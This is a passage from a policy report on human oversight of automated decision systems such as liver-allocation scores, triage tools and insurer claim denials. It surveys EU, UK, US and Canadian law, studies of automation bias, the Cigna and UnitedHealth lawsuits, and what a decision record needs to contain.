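| 2 | Which of several prepared structures to use | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure itself | A decision tree |
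| 4 | How the system represents its inputs as well | A neural network |

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 falls outside the Act, level 3 falls inside and level 2 is uncertain. If fitting weights to data already counts as inference, level 1 falls inside too. Poretschkin finds both readings possible and argues that regulators should examine the whole process of building a score. Two liver scores could have equations that look alike even if doctors picked the variables for one and a program picked them for the other.

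Cox regression also fits level 1 a little awkwardly because, in its usual form, the data determine the shape of the baseline survival curve as well as the weights.

The argument that the Act covers the score seems stronger. Annex III includes credit scoring, which banks often do with logistic regression, and it would be odd to list a use but exclude one of the most common ways of doing it. The Commission also describes basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, and statisticians clearly did some modelling to produce the score. Still, a transplant body could argue the opposite in good faith until the Court of Justice rules.

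The score would also have to fit an entry in Annex III. The benefits entry mentions checking who is eligible for health care, while the liver score ranks people whom doctors have already accepted. But the home-care example also involves ranking people who already qualify. The entry also covers private bodies to which a public authority has delegated the work. If the score is an AI system, it is therefore probably high-risk.

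This is an unsatisfactory way to decide who gets protection. A bad weight harms a patient just as much when a committee chose it as when a regression produced it, and either way the patient needs someone who can correct it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is about design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

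- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As well as providing for people to override individual decisions, the Act requires a deployer to suspend use of the system and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

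These duties match most of the definition of meaningful human control. The main omission is that neither article requires that an overseer have enough time to examine a case, though a regulator could perhaps treat an impossible workload as a lack of support.

It is also unclear who could oversee an organ ranking, since Ruth's surgeon can't change the order. An overseer who could correct the ranking would need to see the whole list and have the authority to move Daniel ahead of Ruth. Few transplant bodies would want to give a night duty officer that power, with good reason. A power to pause one offer while someone checks the data might be a sensible compromise, as long as the check takes only minutes.

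Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27. They must describe whom the system will affect, what could go wrong, how oversight will work and how people can complain, and report the results to the authorities. High-risk systems listed under critical infrastructure are exempt, so a power company could use one without having to assess its effects on customers who rely on medical equipment.

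National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to these authorities, but the Act gives a patient no right to have a person decide the case again. For that, the patient would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on national law.

### The start dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. These dates apply whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that by October 2026 European standards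 bodies had published only one of the standards meant to help providers comply.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A health ministry that launched an AI ranking in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act's oversight duties applied. The exemption could also discourage improvements, since correcting a serious flaw in an older design might make the duties apply sooner.

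### Skipping the approval, keeping the oversight

High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone uses them. Article 46 allows a national authority to authorise a system temporarily before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The assessment has to continue in the meantime.

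If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, police and civil-protection authorities can start using the system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the request is refused, they have to stop at once and discard all the results.

Discarding a system's results works for a list of suspects, but it can't undo sending an ambulance to the wrong house. The more important protection is that, although the Act relaxes the paperwork in an emergency, a system must still meet the design requirements, including those on human oversight, before an authority may authorise it. The deployer's duties under Article 26 also still apply under Article 46.

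### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

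Most organisations may now automate significant decisions on any ordinary legal basis, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive information, including health data. A fully automated decision that uses it needs explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The liver score uses health data throughout, so the relaxed rules shouldn't make much difference to Daniel.

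The UK's data protection regulator says in its guidance that reviewers have to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. They must also have the authority to go against the recommendation. Routinely applying the system's answer is not enough. The regulator can order an organisation to stop and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can go to court.

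England's shielding list would mostly satisfy these rules, because GPs could correct it at any time. People the model left off would find the safeguards harder to use, because they had no letter to contest.

Ministers can also make regulations specifying that a certain kind of human involvement is, or isn't, meaningful. The regulations could help by clarifying how much review is enough, which is hard to judge. They could also let a government declare a weak form of review sufficient, although Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

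### American rules for agencies, hospitals and insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its rules depend on who is using the system.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. "Principal basis" resembles the European court's "draws strongly", and here too a system is still covered if a human signs the decision. The memorandum excludes rules written entirely by people but includes learned systems, however simple, so it would cover a federal score built by regression without the argument over paragraph 42.

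Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices. They must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system.

The agency's chief AI officer may also waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office, review it every year and publish a summary. The waiver doesn't require an emergency, and the agency grants it to itself. Article 46 is much stricter, because a separate authority decides and the oversight requirements stay in place. The memorandum also creates no rights that a person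 could enforce in court.

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and insurers that take federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

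The rule covers both automated and non-automated tools, from neural networks to paper triage forms. It doesn't require a person to make the decision, and a decision that follows a biased score can break the rule whether a doctor or a program makes it. The health department's civil-rights office, which enforces the rule, had stressed in a March 2020 bulletin on triage that civil-rights law stays in force during an emergency.

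California has gone furthest in reserving a decision for people. Since January 2025, under SB 1120, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may decide for a health insurer to deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Insurers can use AI to help, but it must draw on the patient's own medical history and can't rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the software. Insurers must normally decide within five working days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

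California's law lets insurers use software to approve care. As in Spain, where police may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, the software can err only in the safer direction unless a person agrees. This rule suits classification but wouldn't work for allocating livers, because giving a liver to one patient means refusing it to another. The law doesn't stop an insurer from giving its doctors more denials than they can review properly.

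### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers the federal government's administrative decisions, such as those on benefits and immigration. It applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, and names rules-based systems and regression as examples. This scope is much simpler to apply than the EU's, because an agency can assess how much harm its formula could do without first working out whether the formula is AI.

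Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, from level I, where the effects are minor, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. A system can decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points in the process and a person must make the final decision. Agencies also need a contingency plan at these two levels in case the system becomes unavailable, which makes suspending the system more realistic.

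At every level, agencies have to tell people how they can challenge a decision. The directive is an internal government policy, so the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, is mainly responsible for enforcing it. People can still ask a federal court to review the decision itself. The directive does not cover provinces or hospitals, so it could guarantee a human decision on a federal pension claim but not on a patient's place in the queue for a liver.

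### What governments can suspend in an emergency

Governments can also set aside some of these protections through emergency powers. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU countries pass laws restricting Article 22 for purposes such as public health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. In May 2020 Hungary's government suspended the deadlines for answering people's data requests during its COVID-19 emergency. The EU's data protection authorities replied that a state of emergency isn't enough on its own to justify restricting people's data rights, and that suspending them with no clear time limit is unlawful.

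In the UK, ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 that override most other statutes, including those on data protection. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can't amend the Human Rights Act. California's governor can suspend regulatory statutes that would hinder the response to an emergency. These might include the rule on insurers. Canada's Emergencies Act gives the federal government temporary powers that remain subject to the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

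Human-rights treaties limit what governments can do with such powers. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a country temporarily limit (derogate from) some rights in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The country must notify the Council of Europe, the body behind the convention. Ten countries, not including the UK, derogated over COVID-19 in 2020.

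Even in an emergency, countries can't suspend the ban on torture, or the right to life except for deaths caused by lawful acts of war. No treaty lists a right to a human decision among the rights that can't be suspended. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, but its list of grounds omits age and disability, the two traits most at issue in triage.

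The right to life can still affect how officials use a score. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that police who learn of domestic violence must carry out a risk assessment that is "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". Standard checklists can help, but officers must make their own assessment and can't simply rely on the victim's view of the danger. An officer who accepted a low VioGén rating despite clear evidence of a threat could therefore put Spain in breach of the convention, even during a national emergency. This duty comes closer to requiring human judgment than most laws on automation do, though it exists to protect the woman's life and doesn't guarantee her a human decision.

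### Which points of control the law leaves open

Most of these laws focus on individual cases and do much less to govern what a score should achieve. Impact assessments require officials to write down the score's purpose, and anti-discrimination law rules out some choices, but neither gives patients a vote on whether to count five years of life or twenty.

Laws about a particular resource sometimes fill this gap. Germany's Transplantation Act lists urgency and the chance of success as criteria but leaves the balance between them to medical rules. American transplant regulations require policies that make the best use of donated organs, avoid futile transplants and preserve a hospital's right to decline an offer. These laws do limit a committee, but they are broad enough to let it rank either Ruth or Daniel first.

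In the table, "open" means that the regime has no specific rule on the point. Other laws may still apply.

| Regime | Choosing the goal | Drawing the categories | Deciding or overriding a case | Suspending the system | Hearing an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Open | Limits on using health data | Human involvement, or a permitted exception with safeguards | Regulator can ban the processing | Right to contest, except where a law sets other safeguards |
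| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider must state the purpose; the choice is open | Checks on data and bias | Overseer must be able to override | Stop function; user must suspend a dangerous system | Complaint to a regulator; no right to a new decision |
| UK data law | Open | Limits on using health data | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards | Regulator can order a stop | Right to contest and to human intervention |
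| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency must state the purpose; the choice is open | Testing and impact assessment | Suitable oversight, unless waived | Agency must stop if it doesn't comply, unless waived | Human review where appropriate, unless waived |
| US health anti-discrimination rule | Open, if not discriminatory | Checks on traits such as race and disability | Open | Open | Complaint to the civil-rights office |
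| California's insurance law | Open | Must consider the patient's own history | Only a clinician may refuse care | Open | Left to existing insurance appeals |
| Canada's directive | Agency must state the purpose; the choice is open | Testing for bias | Human final decision at levels III and IV | Contingency plan at levels III and IV | Agency must explain how to challenge |

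## Whether human reviewers change the outcome

The EU's AI Act, the UK's data law and Canada's directive all rely on a person to notice and correct a system's errors. Experiments suggest that how well people do this depends a lot on how their employer sets up the job.

### Three ways to share triage with a machine

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, ran a simulated emergency unit in February 2021, when the Dutch feared running out of hospital beds. They asked 21 volunteers, none of whom worked in or studied medicine, to play the doctor. In each round, 16 infected patients arrived in quick succession. Using a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines, the volunteer had to send each patient to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds), or home.

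Everyone did the first round alone. They then did three more, in random order, with a software agent:

- **Advice:** the agent showed data on earlier patients and recommended a decision, and the volunteer decided.
- **Shared work:** the volunteer assigned some patients to the agent, which handed back those whose scores were too close to separate.
- **Autonomy:** the agent triaged everyone, following guidelines and values that it had received beforehand.

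The researchers measured control in three ways. For subjective control, they asked volunteers how much control they had felt and whether they were content with the decisions. For normative control, they counted how many decisions an experienced ambulance nurse judged to fit the guidelines. For moral control, they checked whether decisions matched what the volunteer had said about the importance of a patient's age, sex, job and marital status.

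Volunteers followed the guidelines most often when they shared the work, less often when they got advice, and least often when they worked alone. The autonomous agent showed no statistically significant improvement over volunteers working alone. More simulated patients survived with advice or shared work than with the autonomous agent, although the researchers don't claim that their model of patients' health was medically valid.

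Yet volunteers felt about equally in control in all four rounds, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are. With the autonomous agent, volunteers felt less moral burden and several said they felt less involved, which could be a problem if reviewers are supposed to answer for the results.

The measure of moral control failed. Scores were close to zero in every round, even when volunteers made all the decisions themselves, probably because a few direct questions didn't capture what they cared about. This also weakens the result for the autonomous agent, which followed their answers to those questions. But the agent in the shared design used the same answers, and that design produced the best results, so poor instructions can't fully explain the autonomous agent's result.

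The experiment had 21 volunteers and no doctors, so it can't show how a hospital should use AI. The nurse also judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left. A volunteer who sent a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward, to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse, could therefore lose marks for a sensible decision. The researchers didn't count how many of the agent's mistakes the volunteers caught.

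### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested this more directly between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they diagnosed six fictitious patients with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group got sound suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

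Patel, who writes a newsletter on health-care innovation, reports that three of the six cases contained errors. Doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 points.

In the trial, training and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice didn't protect doctors from its mistakes. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it.

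*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the six cases again contained serious errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light produced by three different language models. The second group scored significantly higher.

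All 72 doctors had AI training, so warnings about particular cases helped beyond what that training had done. But the warnings also come from machines, and if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Half the cases also contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real tool, and doctors who rarely see a mistake may be less alert to one.

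### Nurses who did better with a tool

Automated advice can improve people's decisions overall, despite automation bias. Taylor and colleagues studied an AI triage tool in three American emergency departments. Cheng (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* that nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately after the tool was introduced, and that patients moved through the departments faster.

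*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that predicts a patient's risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission from their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems. Within seconds it recommends an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and explains the recommendation in plain language. The nurse can choose another level.

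Nurses identified more critically ill patients without rating more patients as urgent. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2, the most urgent, fell from about 27% to 25%, while the share at levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, rose from 24% to 35%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 minutes of that to the tool.

The study compared the 180 days before the hospitals introduced the tool with the 180 days after, at dates between 2021 and 2023, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to any difference. Some of the follow-up's researchers, including Levin, work for diagnostics companies.

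These results also do not show how much the nurses' own judgment added. A department with a good tool could improve because nurses correct its mistakes or because they follow it. A nurse who agrees with the tool unusually often may be deferring to it, or may be skilled enough to reach the same answers alone.

### Why the override rate proves little

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers depart from a system, and a healthy-looking number is reassuring. But suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Overriding a wrong decision corrects it, and overriding a right one creates a new error, so:

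errors left = original errors − errors caught + errors introduced

| What the reviewer does | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 50 at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Overrides 50 true errors | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides freely | 200 | 80 | 120 | 140 |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 5% of the decisions. The first chooses at random, so only about 5 of the 50 overrides correct an error and the rest create new ones, leaving about 140 errors. The second overrides only wrong decisions and leaves 50 errors. A third reviewer catches 80% of the system's mistakes but overturns enough correct decisions to do as much harm as the random reviewer.

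If a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer reduces errors only by overriding more wrong decisions than right ones. Because there are 900 right decisions, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. If the system improves until only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. More accurate systems therefore need more discerning reviewers, and a reviewer who reduced errors in one version of a system may increase them in a later, more accurate version.

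Counting each error once treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an emergency does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the organisation should count each missed emergency as ten false alarms.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Spanish police who leave a VioGén risk level unchanged may agree with it or be deferring to it.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many they introduce, an organisation needs to know the right answers. It can take a random sample of cases, including ones the reviewer accepted, and have experts decide them without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. It can also put known errors into practice cases, as the researchers did in Pakistan. The test needs to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 30 of 40 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 60% to 86%.

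Good results in a test may not last when reviewers are busy, so the organisation should also record how long they spend on each case and find out whether staff are penalised for going against the system. Two American health insurers are in court over allegations related to these issues.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, uses a review process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of illnesses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for a denial.

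In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign off 50 claims. Pennsylvania's waiver reviewers had much more time per case. Cigna's doctors also got monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these claims.

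Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers say the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. They say PxDx speeds up approvals, and that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but doctors can rubber-stamp denials from a lookup table as easily as those from a neural network.

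The former executive who helped create PxDx told ProPublica that it was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or harmful. If the list is right, a slower review would find few mistakes, but the doctor's signature would also add nothing, and patients would depend entirely on the list.

Giving reviewers more time would not by itself have helped Nick van Terheyden, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test and this test had found one. An outside doctor overturned the denial seven months after the test.

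Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials that Cigna's customers appealed were reversed. Suppose both figures hold for PxDx and every appeal was decided correctly. Then 4% of all denials were wrong and 1% were right, but nobody has checked the other 95%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it would be a mistake to apply the 80% reversal rate to all denials.

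Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reported that a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx proceed on 31 March 2025. He dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans, but some of them can still argue that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests and violated California's unfair-competition law. In August, the two sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients have until 29 October to apply to sue on behalf of a whole class of members. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

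### Staying within 1% of the prediction

The suit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns nH Predict, a program that projects how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Former patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing-home care. UnitedHealth's health-services company, Optum, replied that the tool isn't used for coverage decisions and only helps inform families and carers about what a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

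Even if that is true, the tool could still influence decisions through staff targets that make overrides rare without forbidding them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the days the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each staff member's average, a staff member could keep one patient longer only by sending others home earlier.

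The suit survives mainly as a contract case, because UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the firm behind it. The increase is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong or whether the program caused them.

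The order, issued in March, may produce better evidence. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how an internal AI board oversaw it. It must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended when care should end. It doesn't have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the program. The personnel records are probably more useful than the code for judging whether staff were free to disagree with the program.

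Under the timetable in Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were also disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about premiums. Neither insurer has yet faced a trial, so the central allegations remain unproven.

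### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require a person to oversee government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies can legitimise faulty tools. A promise of human review reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system it might not otherwise have been able to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

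Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

The first part of Green's argument now looks a little too pessimistic. Doctors who saw case-by-case warnings did better than doctors who didn't, so people's ability to oversee a system isn't fixed. But somebody had to design and test those warnings, which supports Green's view that the agency should have to prove its case. Few offices would offer such good conditions unless required to. Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, Green told the *Financial Times* in a comment quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

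A patient who reads that physicians make the decisions will reasonably assume a doctor considered their case. If the doctor only signs a batch of denials, the promise of a physician's decision makes the patient less likely to question the result.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

Some researchers would reply that the greater danger is too much human discretion. In a study at seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system, 574 nurses predicted whether each of more than 46,000 emergency patients would need admission. According to Digital Health Insights, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, a difference of roughly 1,700 patients. Among patients who were admitted, the nurses had predicted 64.8% of the admissions and the model 70.8%.

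*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also reports that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no significant improvement. This challenges the idea that a person and a machine together always do better than the machine alone.

The result is still narrow. Predicting an admission isn't the same as deciding who gets treatment first, and the comparison used the threshold that suited the model best. The model also used triage notes, which included some of what the nurses had noticed, so it would have had less information without nurses to examine patients.

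Discretion can also reduce total errors while distributing them less fairly. Suppose a system makes 50 errors against patients in each of two groups, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in one group but only 20% in the other. Total errors fall from 100 to 60, but 40 of those remaining affect the second group and 20 affect the first. An organisation should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many they introduce in each group. Otherwise it might blame the software for a gap that its reviewers created.

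Review also takes time. If one doctor spends two minutes checking the urgency of each of 30 patients before anyone is treated, the last patient waits an hour for the check. In an emergency, that delay could kill more people than the review saves.

### Before, afterwards or not at all

Human review before a decision makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, there is time to examine the case, and the reviewer has information that the system lacks. Taking a patient off a ventilator is the clearest example, because the doctor at the bedside may know that a bad score reflects an old disability. Ending someone's nursing-home care is another example, because a frail patient may not recover from being sent home too early. The reviewer needs enough time for each case and must not have a target that rewards agreeing with the system.

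Organisations don't have to review every case to the same depth. A system can refer the cases it is least certain about to human reviewers, as the agent in TNO's shared design does, but they won't see the mistakes it makes confidently. Reviewing a random sample of the other cases would catch some of those. Where only a refusal can do serious harm, reviewers can concentrate on refusals, as California's insurance law requires.

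When an organisation can reverse a decision quickly and cheaply, it is often better to review it afterwards. Cigna's PxDx claims suit this approach because the patients have already had their tests, so a wrong denial costs them money but doesn't delay the test. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so carefully reviewing every claim would waste money. An insurer could instead pay small claims automatically and audit a sample, or apply a published list and reopen every similar denial when an appeal exposes a mistake in it. If only one patient in twenty appeals, the insurer can't rely on appeals alone to find mistakes.

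Case-by-case review is least suitable when nobody has time for it, as with relays that cut off power in half a second, or when the reviewer can see only one of the people competing for a resource, as with a surgeon who is offered a liver. It is also the wrong choice when a fair test shows that reviewers cause more harm than they prevent. In these cases, people should instead test the system before use, check its results across everyone it affects, and keep a working way to switch it off. Such checks could have caught the error that put liver-cancer patients too low in the UK's ranking. Surgeons had little chance of seeing that error because they reviewed single offers.

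## Holding someone to account when the system is the only record

Suppose Daniel asks why he got no liver in a particular week. The surgeon who took the phone call considered only Ruth. The coordinator relayed the offer for the patient at the top of a list, and the committee that designed the formula had finished its work years before. None of them decided to pass over Daniel, so none of them wrote down a reason. If there was a reason, it lay in the program and the numbers it used that night.

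An official who had refused Daniel could at least try to remember why. A program records only what its developers set it to record, and by the time Daniel asks about the refusal, his blood tests, the other patients and the software may all have changed.

### What a decision record has to contain

A decision record consists of the stored inputs, system version, output and human actions that someone can use to reconstruct a decision. It is good enough if a person who wasn't there can get the same result from it.

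In an invented offer dated 14 September 2019, NHSBT's liver program names Ruth for a liver, and Daniel isn't on the list. The date falls in a real period when the program contained an untested change, made on 11 September, that altered how many patients it listed by name. Staff removed the change on 19 September.

| What to store | Why this offer needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs: every fact about the donor and patients as it stood at that moment, with gaps marked | A rerun with Daniel's latest blood tests would score a different, perhaps sicker, man |
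| Software version | The version in use on the 14th wasn't the one in use on the 10th or the 20th |
| Parameters: weights, survival curves, cut-offs | NHSBT replaced the weights in October 2022, so today's would give other scores |
| Random draws | One liver in ten goes to a separate list by lot, and a rerun would draw again |
| Competing candidates, including those the program removed and at which step | Daniel may be missing because of the fault, or because his weight was too far from the donor's |
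| Output: the whole ranking with scores | It fixes what the surgeon could have known |
| Human actions: who answered, when, what they chose and why | Ruth's surgeon might have declined, and the liver would have moved on |

With all this, an investigator can run the program twice. The first run uses the faulty version and should reproduce the list exactly as it appeared that night. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record. The second run uses the version the committee approved. If Daniel comes below Ruth there too, the fault made no difference to him this time. If he comes first, the fault deprived him of an offer, though his surgeon might still have turned the liver down.

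The inputs to each allocation take up little storage. With 600 patients on the list (an invented figure), 16 facts about each and six about the donor come to about 9,600 numbers, or 77 kilobytes. Storing the inputs for all 4,910 livers that reached the adult lists in the scheme's first seven and a half years would take under 400 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping old versions of the software working takes more effort.

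To its credit, NHSBT can date the fault to the day. But its statistical review can't settle Daniel's question. Eight days are about 0.3% of the period it covers, so a mistake that deprived one man of a liver wouldn't be visible in the averages.

### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act requires part of such a record. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life, in enough detail to trace how it worked. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the data that led to a match and the people who checked it. The article has no such list for organ rankings and doesn't mention competing candidates.

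Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Some appeals take longer than that. The American patient whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover waited seven months for an outside doctor to overturn the denial. The liver score predicts survival over five years, so checking its predictions against what happened would require records kept for at least that long. Developers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in 2035 might be able to find out how a system worked in general but not what it did in Daniel's case.

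If a decision significantly affects someone in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 gives them a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the organisation that made it. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III but not critical infrastructure, so a family couldn't use it if an AI system cut off their power. Triage software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't covered either. The article doesn't entitle anyone to see the logs. Because the right depends on the high-risk category, whose main duties now start in December 2027, it probably has little to apply to before then.

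### An explanation of what was actually done

People in the EU can already ask for an explanation under data protection law, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court of Justice of the European Union set out how much they can expect. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated check rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

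A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list resembles a decision record. It included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also provide the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

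The EU judges didn't adopt that list. They held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, nor would a description of every step, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" rule out tidy accounts like the one CK received, which didn't match the result the phone company had acted on. But an explanation that a customer can follow gives much less detail than an investigator needs to repeat the calculation, and a person who gets only the explanation has to trust that it is true.

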